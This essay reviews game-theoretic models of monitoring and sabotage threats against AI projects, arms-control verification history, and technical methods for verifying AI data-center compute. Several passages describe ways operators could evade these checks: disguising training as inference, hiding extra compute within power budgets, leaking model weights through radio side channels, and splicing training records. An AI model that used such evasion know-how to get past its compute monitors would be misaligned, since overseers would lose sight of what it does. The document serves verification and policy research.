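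An observer that receives no news grows more suspicious over time because the program may have advanced. Suppose a program has a 10 percent chance each month of completing the first stage and, once there, a 20 percent chance of completing the second. Using the formula in Bas and Coe's online appendix, the observer's estimate that the program is in the second stage would be 8 percent after one month without news, 23 percent after four and 38 percent after twelve. It would level off at 44 percent, because a program that had reached the second stage long ago would probably have produced a weapon by now, and Bas and Coe assume that everyone would know at once if it had.

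If a state attacked as soon as its estimate passed 20 percent, it would attack in the fourth month. The observer in the model also considers what it might learn by waiting and the losses from war that waiting would delay.

Here, unlike in the calculations above, a mistaken war happens when the observer has heard nothing for too long and attacks a program that is still in the first stage. There are no false alarms, because reports of the program's stage are always correct when they arrive. Better monitoring makes mistaken wars less likely, since long silences become rarer and the observer is generally more willing to wait for news.

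Better monitoring usually makes proliferation less likely, because the observer catches more programs in the second stage. But when monitoring is poor and the observer is impatient, better monitoring can make proliferation more likely. It produces more reports that the program is still in the first stage, and each report gives the program more time to succeed.

Slowing a program down can backfire in a similar way. When progress becomes harder, the observer waits longer, and the extra waiting can more than cancel the delay. This is a reason for caution about low-level sabotage of AI projects, since a state that has quietly damaged a rival's training runs may conclude that it has plenty of time and watch less urgently than it should. The effect appears only when the slowdown is large enough to change the date of the planned attack, and a smaller slowdown just makes the program less likely to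 succeed.

Bas and Coe compared their theory with historical programs and found that a program's progress, and intelligence estimates of it, explained most of the outcomes. One of their tests covers 22 episodes. They counted a program as nearing success if an intelligence estimate's most likely range began within four years. They acknowledge that few of the primary sources are public, so for Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2003 and 2005 they had to assume that the United States or Israel seriously considered an attack. Dropping those cases didn't materially change the results.

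In this model, the observer benefits because success becomes visible, which may not be true of an AI project. A state that acquires nuclear weapons usually wants others to know, and a test explosion is hard to hide, but a developer whose system had begun to improve itself might have good reason to hide it. A long silence could then also mean that the project had already succeeded. There would be no upper limit on the observer's suspicion, but attacking would be less valuable because it might come too late.

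### Sharing the decision with allies

Independent evidence is the quickest way to raise confidence in an alarm, and allies may be able to provide it. Aambø, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, models an alliance that jointly owns its means of retaliation and must vote on using them. Each member receives a signal that reflects both its own intelligence and its willingness to act, and a voting rule turns these signals into a decision. A strict rule prevents wrongful retaliation but makes the threat less credible.

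The effect is large if the members' errors are independent. Suppose four allies each have the monitoring described earlier, with 80 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms, and start from the same 5 percent estimate.

| Votes needed to attack | Chance of attacking a violator | Chance of attacking a compliant project | Chance that the target has violated, given an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state acting alone | 80% | 10% | 30% |
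| One of four | 99.8% | 34% | 13% |
| Two of four | 97% | 5% | 49% |
| Three of four | 82% | 0.4% | 92% |
| Four of four | 41% | 0.01% | 99.5% |

Requiring three votes out of four gives slightly better detection than relying on a single state, and far fewer mistakes. In simulations of a four-member alliance, Aambø found that equal votes generally performed best and that leaving the decision to one member performed worst. A majority threshold usually gave the best balance between catching real attacks and avoiding false alarms. But the measure of that balance weights the two error rates equally, and K and V may differ greatly.

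Aambø calls the results illustrative and names several simplifications. The members don't influence one another, they vote honestly according to their signals, and only the adversary behaves strategically. The most important assumption here is that the members' signals are independent, because close allies share intelligence. If all four relied on the same satellite images, every voting rule in the table would perform the same as one state acting alone, and a unanimous vote would look like strong confirmation without adding any evidence. The model also concerns retaliation for an attack or incident, which gives members an event to investigate, whereas crossing an AI threshold might leave much less to examine.

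### When the danger is shared

All these models leave out the risk that a reckless AI project could bring disaster on everyone, including the state that ran it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this shared risk would not make rivals hold back without a threat of sabotage, although many people find it reassuring.

In Tan's model, preemption means deploying a system before the rival does, not attacking the rival. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work, and the winner takes nearly everything. If the system goes wrong, both suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it. A player that waits expects the other to deploy, so it faces the same risk of catastrophe either way. The harm from a catastrophe therefore doesn't affect its choice, however large that harm is. Making the catastrophe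 worse widens the conditions under which players deploy even though they expect an overall loss.

Tan proposes two remedies, a liability that falls only on the player who deploys and an agreement to share the winner's prize. The model doesn't include sabotage, but the threat of it would resemble the liability. Sabotage falls only on the state that crosses the threshold, so the loss wouldn't cancel out. An agreement to share the benefits of AI would lower d, and the tables above suggest that this could matter more than any likely improvement in monitoring.

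The result depends on the race already being under way, with each player treating the other's advance as given. A state that threatens sabotage is trying to keep the other from advancing. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also from 2025, in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from an AI disaster would exceed the advantage of being first. Tan also says that verifying AI research would slow the race during development but make its last stage less stable. At that stage, the gain from crossing would be highest and a mistaken all-clear would do the most harm.

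### When weakness invites attack

In all the models above, the inspector wants to attack a project that has crossed the threshold and leave the others alone. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) reverses this. A big power faces a small one that may be trying to acquire advanced weapons. The big power's leader may be someone who would always attack, someone who never would, or an opportunist who attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed. There is a small chance that the small power's leader is a dangerous type who might share the weapons with terrorists. In the model, inspectors cost almost nothing and never make mistakes.

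Perfect inspection encourages a small power to arm, because it can expect an opportunistic leader of the big power to attack if inspections show that it is unarmed. If the big power is unsure, that doubt gives the small power some protection, so it has less need of weapons. When weapons are costly enough to develop, every type of leader in the big power prefers not to know, because the small power is then less likely to arm. However, this uncertainty also means that an opportunist sometimes attacks a country that turns out to be armed.

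Jelnov and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about ambiguity, and they attribute the difference to what the attacker wants. In their model, less reliable intelligence never makes a bomb less likely, because the attacker wants to destroy the bomb and has no interest in attacking a country without one. Sabotage of AI projects looks more like their case, since its stated purpose is to stop the most dangerous work.

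The AI case could come to resemble Baliga and Sjöström's if crossing the threshold made a project safer from attack, as it might if the AI system could defend its own data centers against hackers. A rival that proved it was below the threshold would then also prove that it was still vulnerable, so more accurate monitoring would give it a reason to cross sooner. Baliga and Sjöström attribute the problem to the big power's inability to promise credibly that it won't attack a country that inspectors have found unarmed. A state that wanted to inspect its rival's AI projects would have to make the same promise believable.

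## Why a state may refuse to be inspected

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because whatever inspectors learn about a site would also help someone attack it. Military spending took about 2.2 percent of the world's output in 2016, and rivals could keep the same balance of power if they all spent less. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each expects the others to cheat in secret, but this doesn't explain why a state wouldn't prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

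### How much monitoring a deal needs, and how much it can bear

In their model, one state may arm and another may monitor it. In each period the monitoring state either offers a settlement or takes a costly action, which could be a war, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own. The state that may arm decides whether to admit inspectors and then whether to invest secretly in weapons. The investment costs k and succeeds within the period with probability λ, and everyone finds out if it does. If it doesn't succeed, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors have access.

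A deal saves both sides the costs of arming and conflict. The monitoring state can offer up to the whole of that saving, S, as a reward for compliance. Let G be what a state gains by arming successfully instead of suffering the punishment for cheating. If we ignore the discount on future payoffs, the state complies when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. With S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, a state that has a 10 percent chance of success in each period complies if τ is at least 33 percent. If the state can arm twice as fast, τ must be at least 88 percent. If intelligence gathering alone reaches the required level, the deal doesn't need inspections.

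τ also has an upper limit. Closer inspections reveal more about the inspected state's defenses. At some point the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal, so the inspected state won't allow that much access. If compliance requires a τ of 88 percent but the inspected state can safely allow only 60 percent, no inspection arrangement will work, even though both sides would be better off with a deal.

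If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no upper limit on how much inspection a state could accept, and Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. This is more hopeful than the sabotage calculations, in which no amount of monitoring could deter a violator whose gain was large enough. The results differ because the monitoring state in Coe and Vaynman's model also rewards compliance, while a state that only threatens sabotage offers nothing more than to leave the inspectee alone. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results hold when both states can arm.

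### Evidence from past negotiations

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on negotiations from three periods.

| Negotiation | Could intelligence alone detect cheating? | What inspections would have exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, ships took years to build in the open | Not an issue | Limits without inspections |
| Armies and air forces, same period | No, civilian factories and conscripts could switch quickly | Weak defenses and low stocks | No limits |
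| Iraq, 1991–2003 | No | How to find and overthrow Saddam Hussein | No lasting deal |
| US and Soviet long-range missiles, after spy satellites (SALT I) | Yes | Not an issue | Limits without inspections |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No, launchers were mobile | Permitted missiles, stealth technology, radar | No treaty |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Much less, under new procedures | Treaty with inspections |

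Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programs also ran his personal security. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites like these, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

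A refusal is weak evidence of a violation when a compliant state would also have good reason to refuse. If every violator would turn inspectors away, and so would 80 percent of compliant states in Iraq's position, a refusal should raise a 5 percent estimate of a violation to only about 6 percent.

The missile talks show that the same two rivals can move from deadlock to agreement. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. In the second round it proposed regular access to a single missile factory, with a sensor to detect whether a departing missile was the banned type. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment.

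Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows the cases were important, but not how often the same conflict ruined other negotiations. They also argue that thorough inspections could have settled the question in Iraq, since the Iraq Survey Group later did so at modest cost. But the group did its work after the invasion had removed Iraq's government.

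Other scholars put more weight on politics. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of technical calculation, and opponents of a treaty could always point to some way of cheating that inspectors might miss. Coe and Vaynman reply that such opponents have influence only because states refuse the inspections that would satisfy them. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that verification matters only once both sides want a deal. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, her 2026 book argues that uncertainty from leadership changes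 or unrest can make arms control possible.

The objection that a state may not want a deal seems the most serious for AI. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is possible because arming wastes resources, but AI development also produces things people want. Daley acknowledges that a leading state that expects a permanent advantage has little reason to give its rival warning.

### Why AI is a hard case

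*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) refines the theory with two properties of a technology. When a weapon looks like its civilian counterpart, inspectors have to look more closely to tell them apart. When the technology is built into much of the economy and the armed forces, a close look exposes more unrelated secrets. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it has both properties.

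Daley is less pessimistic about the hardware, because a large training cluster is easier to monitor than a biology laboratory. But the same cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the military. To check whether a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips there are, how they connect and how busy they have been. The answers would also show where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work.

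A saboteur would want to know the same things as an inspector. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran covered reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because access to the bases might have given the United States targeting information. They cite Austin Long's article *If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal*.

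Under a sabotage regime, though, targeting information also strengthens the threat. In the example where the inspectee gains 3 from a violation and loses 9 from a successful attack, the threat deters if the chance of detection times the chance that an attack works is at least 25 percent. Suppose the inspector gains 40 from crippling a competitor's data center, even if the competitor has complied, and loses 20 by launching an attack. The inspector then benefits on average from attacking a compliant site if the chance of success is above 50 percent. Without inspections, the inspector detects nothing and an attack works 20 percent of the time. The more inspectors see, the more likely an attack is to work.

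| Rise in an attack's chance of success for each 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter a violation | Most detection the inspectee can safely allow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 72% | 100% |
| 5 points | 53% | 60% |
| 10 points | 41% | 30% |

As inspections reveal more about how to attack, the inspector needs to detect fewer violations, but the safe limit falls faster. In the last row, no level of inspection works. A gain of 9 could not be deterred in any row, because deterring it takes an attack that works at least half the time, and an attack that reliable would also be tempting to use against a compliant site.

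The inspectee's power to retaliate makes inspection less risky for it. If that power raised the inspector's loss from an attack to 30, attacking a compliant site would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 75 percent, and the limit in the last row would rise to 55 percent. Nuclear-armed states might therefore tolerate more inspection than Iraq could. But fear of retaliation would also make the inspector slower to attack a real violator.

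### Secure enough and insecure enough

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, argues that using the threat of sabotage to win inspections, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, is circular. The threatening state must be able to see violations for its threat to work, but it can't see them until the threat has won it access. It could threaten something other than AI projects, but states have good reason to resist such blackmail. Espionage partly avoids the circularity because it provides some observation from the start. But a threat based on espionage deters only the violations that espionage would catch, so it gives the rival little reason to grant more access.

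Barnett and Scher see a conflict between keeping terrorists out of AI projects and letting rival governments observe them. Inspection by agreement could ease part of this conflict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using strong security to keep model weights inside a data center and monitoring that data center closely. The security would then help inspectors, because they would not need to search for copies of the weights elsewhere.

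The threat of attack is harder to reconcile with good security. A government's hackers often rely on the same kinds of flaws that criminals use, so fixing them also removes some of the milder forms of sabotage. This leaves states more dependent on missile strikes, which leaders would order only on very strong evidence. Barnett and Scher also ask whether states might run out of usable methods as each side strengthens its defenses. They look for a "palatable and viable version" of putting bombs under each other's data centers, though no government seems likely to accept one.

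### Ways to reveal less

A neutral body could have full access and report only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would need to trust its honesty and its ability to keep secrets. A state has reason for doubt, because the United States reportedly penetrated UNSCOM, the United Nations inspection commission in Iraq. Daley proposes a jointly run secretariat that would receive narrowly defined records of chip use and ask for access only when something looked wrong.

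Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with such arrangements, but AI has no counterpart to the IAEA. States may also never use the access rights a treaty gives them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another member, but nobody had ever carried one out, according to a 2021 source cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

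Another approach is to build devices that report only whether a state is complying. Inspectors under the intermediate-range missile treaty used equipment that told missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). For AI, the closest existing technology is confidential computing, which lets a chip run code that both sides have approved without showing either side the other's data. Nvidia sells chips with this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt they could withstand an attack by a major state's intelligence service.

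A stronger version would add a secure processor to each chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. They also thought that most verification methods still needed years of research. Cryptography can prove a claim about a computation without revealing the data, but it takes a lot of computing time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a 2024 experiment in which proving a single use of a fairly small language model took 803 seconds.

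Each side would also have to trust the device. *If you can't trust, then verify* argues that rivals probably never will trust a shared chip design, because each would suspect the other's spies of tampering with it. It proposes relying on physical inspection and optical splitters, which copy the light in a data cable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), however, concludes that serious effort could make data center rules verifiable within a few years using special-purpose hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) also predicts that the problems will become manageable if developers prepare secure, private inspection methods before governments need them.

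Limits on what inspectors may take away are simpler to write into a treaty, and the missile negotiators relied on them. A state can also keep military work out of the data centers it declares, so that inspectors have less to see. Daley thinks AI will make such limits harder to enforce. Even a series of monthly totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a future AI system might extract more from stored records than anyone can today. The inspected state would then release less, and the inspector, left with more doubt, would demand more access, which could make a deal harder to reach.

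Daley proposes testing how much information each monitoring channel leaks under repeated use, limiting how long inspectors keep the data, and letting the inspected state audit how they used it. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but Daley says this doesn't show that the method would work against a state.

Monitored data centers also need defenses against hidden signals. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) is mainly about an owner who smuggles data past the inspector's monitors. Ordinary memory chips give off radio waves that can carry 100,000 bits a second through 15 centimeters of concrete. The paper's design surrounds groups of racks with sheet metal, filters the power lines, jams stray signals and adds surprise inspections. The goal is to limit secret traffic to a few thousand bits a second. At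 5,000 bits a second, copying out a model with 70 billion weights would take over three years.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost 0.1 to 0.5 percent as much as the racks, not counting guards and inspections. The design is based on three weeks of research, and nobody has built a prototype. It requires protecting the owner's secrets but doesn't specify how. Some of its measures could make an owner more nervous. Inspectors might take servers away to dismantle them. The inspector would also supply equipment that sits close to the chips or on their power lines, and a state that feared sabotage would want to examine every piece of it.

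### Would the inspected state harden or scatter its sites?

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that a state expecting attacks on its AI projects can intercept the attacks, hide or strengthen the targets, or spread the work across spare sites. These measures cost money upfront and may slow AI development, and an attacker can look for targets that remain unprotected. Mueller still recommends reducing obvious weaknesses, and notes that the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it hard to cripple. He also warns that a state can't maximize both its protection and the vulnerability that would reassure its rival.

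A state seems very likely to harden its data centers somewhat, since it has to guard against criminals and wartime enemies even if it trusts its rival to keep an agreement. But according to commentary in War on the Rocks, secure data centers take years to build, while AI models improve within months.

Some kinds of protection hinder monitoring more than others. Thicker walls and air defenses leave a data center as visible as before, and building them may draw attention to it. Better computer security leaves the building and its power lines in view but hides much of what a spy could learn about the work inside. Scattering the chips probably hinders monitoring the most. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centers as well.

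Scattering weakens the threat by making violations harder to detect and attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose monitoring detects 60 percent of violations in time, an attack works 75 percent of the time, and a successful attack causes a loss of 9. The threat can then deter violations that offer a gain of up to about 7.4. If scattering reduced both chances by a third, to 40 and 50 percent, that limit would fall to about 2.3.

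Barnett and Scher suggest that states agree early not to put data centers in bunkers or submarines, and that they start tracking AI chips before anyone has a reason to hide them. A state that joined later, after moving its chips, would have to reveal the new sites. But a state that gives up protection first is relying on its rival's promise not to attack, so it would probably want restrictions on the rival's sabotage in return.

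## Checking what known data centers are doing

When a state has declared a data center and agreed to let inspectors in, the inspectors have to work out what thousands of identical chips are computing, ideally without seeing the model weights or the customers' data.

The idea of checking data centers by sampling their chips comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Under this plan, each chip keeps occasional records of its own work, the operator keeps a fuller record of every training run, and governments track who owns each chip. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips and compare their records with the operator's.

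Later schemes add more ways to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) describes six layers: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, so the others serve as backups. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds on-site inspectors in seven, challenge inspections in six and the re-running of declared work in only three. According to that comparison, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) includes inspectors, cameras, monitoring devices on and off the chip, and cryptographic proof of training, but not re-running.

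| Method | What goes in | What comes out | A typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | A list of serial numbers and access to the racks | A confirmed inventory | A chip that broke or moved without paperwork |
| Measuring power | Readings from a meter the operator can't alter | An estimate of how much computing took place, or what kind | Permitted work with a rhythm like that of training |
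| Tapping the network | Samples or fingerprints of the traffic | A record to compare with the declared work | A software change that nobody declared |
| Recording workloads | Copies of chip memory taken at random times | Evidence of which model a chip was training | A copy whose matching records the operator has lost |
| Re-running work | Saved stages of a training run, with its code and data | A match or a mismatch | An honest result that differs slightly because of hardware noise |
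| Challenge inspection | A suspicion and a right of entry | A direct look at the site and its staff | A search of an innocent site after a bad tip |

### Counting chips and choosing a sample

In Shavit's procedure, the inspector picks a serial number at random and the operator presents that chip, in the data center or at a neutral site. The inspector checks that the number matches, which also shows that the operator hasn't secretly sold the chip. The inspector then reads the chip's records and looks for tampering. Most attacks on a chip's hardware leave physical damage that is very hard to hide.

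Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately if states gave them access. The inspectors would also install cameras, because a count soon goes out of date if chips can leave the building. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the building's design for hidden rooms during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. No published trial seems to have measured how often a chip count would miss a chip or wrongly report one missing.

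Counting a site's chips can rule out some violations without further evidence. At 40% of their peak speed, 1,000 H100s would need about eight years for a training run of 10^26 operations. A site with 50,000 H100s could finish in two months, so the inspector has to look at what the chips are doing.

Suppose 1 percent of chips take part in a violation and the inspector checks 300 at random. The chance that every check lands on an innocent chip is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 percent, so the inspector finds at least one violating chip with a probability of about 95 percent. If a check on a violating chip reveals the violation only half the time, the probability falls to about 78 percent. In general it is

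1 − (1 − x(1 − β))^n,

where x is the share of chips in the violation, β is the miss probability of a single check and n is the number of checks.

The formula assumes that the draws are random and independent, and that missing one violation doesn't make missing another more likely. The last column below assumes instead that the misses have a common cause. In that case, there is a 50 percent chance that the operator has found a trick that defeats every check, and otherwise the checks always work.

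| Checks | Every check works | Each check works half the time, independently | Half the time, no check works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 32% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 48% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

More checks can't make up for a flaw that affects all of them, such as a bug in the software that keeps the records. The draws can also fail to be independent. Suppose the violating chips fill one of 100 equal halls, and the inspector saves time by checking 100 chips in each of three random halls. The chance of finding the violation is then 3 percent, compared with 95 percent if the inspector had drawn the 300 chips at random from all the halls.

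If one in 1,000 checks on compliant chips raises a false alarm, an innocent operator has a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm over 300 checks. At a rate of one in 100, the chance rises to 95 percent.

### Measuring power

Inspectors could use a meter on a power cable to estimate how much computing took place or to recognize what kind it was. The operator's software can't falsify the meter's readings.

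The amount of computation is hard to estimate from power use because the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that it varied about 25-fold on an Nvidia A100 chip, from 0.8 picojoules for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic on the most demanding numbers. An operator can therefore do its declared work with less energy and use the savings for hidden work. Even if inspectors know the number format of the declared work, hidden work could in the worst case reach 116 percent of what the chip could do in that format at full speed. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster format. A real operator might never reach this limit, but in a test the researchers hid 41 percent without using more energy than an honest run.

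Researchers have had more success identifying what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 and distinguished training from inference (the use of a finished model) and from non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy. They also disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of the disguises, a detector trained on the other disguises caught at least 99 percent of the training. For the fourth, which dilutes a light form of fine-tuning, it caught between 48 and 88 percent, but adding a second test that looks for each weight update raised this to at least 98 percent.

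A detector trained on known ways of disguising forbidden work may miss a new one. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work and had it flag anything that looked different. On a single H200, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

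There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce over 1,000 false alarms an hour, which would be too many for a large site. The true rate could be much higher for a busy chip, because the chip ran inference for only half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. With so little inference recorded, Kimpson can say only that the rate during inference is probably below 6.3 false alarms an hour.

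An alarm in this system means that the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. Non-AI computing set off the alarm almost continuously. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which calls for an investigation.

The operator might also tamper with the recordings of permitted work used to set the detector's alarm level. These were 340 five-second recordings, about 28 minutes in total. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to them, the detector missed the best-hidden training run completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors could test the detector now and then with known training, but the test would have to resemble the hidden work, because obvious training still set off the alarm. They would also have to watch the operator while making the original recordings.

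One sensor per chip could mean millions of sensors. A meter on the cable into the whole building would be much simpler to install, and it might still detect large training runs because their power use rises and falls about once a second. The chips compute hard, then draw less power while they exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that tracks this cycle as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

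The best disguise found was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically. This hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result, so a violator would need more chips or more time.

These results come from simulated power readings, not from measurements of real data centers. The day-long test has a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, so running it every day at 100 innocent sites would produce about 36 false alarms a year. Other computing work whose power use has a similar rhythm would add to that number.

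Power readings are most informative when the chips are supposed to be off. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend that if inspectors can't establish what some chips are doing, they should have those chips shut down and keep checking that they stay off. The operator loses the use of the chips, but inspectors don't have to interpret a complicated signal.

### Tapping the network

A tap on the cables can record the data that chips exchange during training. Baker and colleagues calculate that the traffic at one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so inspectors would have to keep only random samples or process the data immediately. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most but require engineers to redesign some of the fastest and most secret parts of the hardware. Taps between servers are more practical but reveal less.

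Analyzing the recorded traffic is a bigger obstacle than tapping it. Inspectors would need to show that the traffic came from the declared program and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. The full method's detection and false alarm rates are therefore unknown.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more modest device that sits where the data center connects to the outside world. It turns all traffic in and out into hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data changes. Inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data. If the inspectors later ask for a particular exchange and the operator substitutes a different one, its hash won't match. Checking the exchange itself would require replaying it on a separate set of computers, which the design doesn't cover. The device also misses traffic between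 the chips inside the data center.

Another approach is to restrict the network so that large training runs become impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to customers but not the huge volume of data that chips exchange during training. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code. Inspectors would then look for unauthorized cables, which is much easier than interpreting traffic.

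### Recording what each chip does

Shavit proposes using the chips to collect evidence. At random moments, software built into each chip would pause the chip's work and copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The operator would store the copy, while a hash of it would stay on the chip or go to a server the inspector trusts. The timing has to be random because an operator that knew when a copy was due could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

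If a chip makes a copy once every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of making at least one in a month. Shavit uses this rate to calculate how many chips to inspect each year for a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run.

| Size of run | If there are 100,000 chips | If there are 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 operations (GPT-3, from 2020) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
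| 10^25 operations | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 operations | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the total stock of chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. For a run of 10^25 operations on 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could do the inspections, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

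This plan's weakness for a sabotage threat is that it detects runs slowly. A run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations spread over a year would occupy about 4 percent of 100,000 chips. At sixty inspections a year, or five a month, each month's inspections would have about an 18 percent chance of catching it, and the cumulative chance would pass 50 percent only in the fourth month. Copies made before the run reaches the limit also don't prove a violation, since the operator might still have stopped in time. Shavit's 90 percent therefore applies to runs that go on to at least twice the limit.

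Both problems are fairly easy to fix. Doing about 60 inspections a month instead of 60 a year would give roughly a 90 percent chance of detection each month. Shavit also suggests setting the inspectors' threshold at a fraction of the real limit, which would give earlier warning but flag more runs that would have stopped before reaching the limit.

All of this assumes that the chips' records can be trusted, and the technology to ensure that isn't ready. The chip must block software that skips the copying, even when a government has the chip in its own laboratory. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in such features of its own and AMD's products in 2024. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

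Many AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for a chip to detect when it was training a model. Until there is one, some chips would have to be exempt, and inspectors could draw conclusions only about the rest.

### Re-running part of a training run

A copy from one chip contains only a slice of a model, so an inspector can learn little from it alone. The operator must also hand over a record of the training run that produced it, including the data, the settings and a series of saved versions of the whole model. The inspector picks a few pairs of consecutive versions and repeats the training from the earlier version to the later one. If the result is close enough to the saved later version, that part of the record passes.

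The repeat takes place in what Shavit calls a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. The inspector learns whether the record passed and whether the run obeyed the rules, but never sees the data. Nobody seems to have built such a cluster for two rival states, so any estimate of how long a check would take or what it would cost is a guess.

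Re-running randomly chosen segments of a record is more likely to catch widespread fraud than a single false segment. If a tenth of the segments were false, repeating 20 would have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. But an operator could join genuine records of two different runs, so that only the segment at the join was false. If the record had 1,000 segments, repeating 20 would find the false one just 2 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest checking every segment with a test that takes less computation, such as one for sudden jumps in the weights.

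A cleverer operator might write training code that loads finished weights hidden in the data. Inspectors can require random starting weights and a random order for the data, which defeats many such tricks. These defenses have had only limited testing, and Baker and colleagues warn that someone could find a new attack. The probability that inspectors would catch a determined government is therefore unknown.

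False alarms arise because chips don't always round numbers the same way or add them in the same order, so the results of two honest runs gradually diverge. Inspectors have to allow some difference, and a violator can try to hide within it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a protocol for fine-tuning and inference that splits the work into blocks and repeats them separately. It uses hashes to detect altered records and requires the results to match within a set tolerance.

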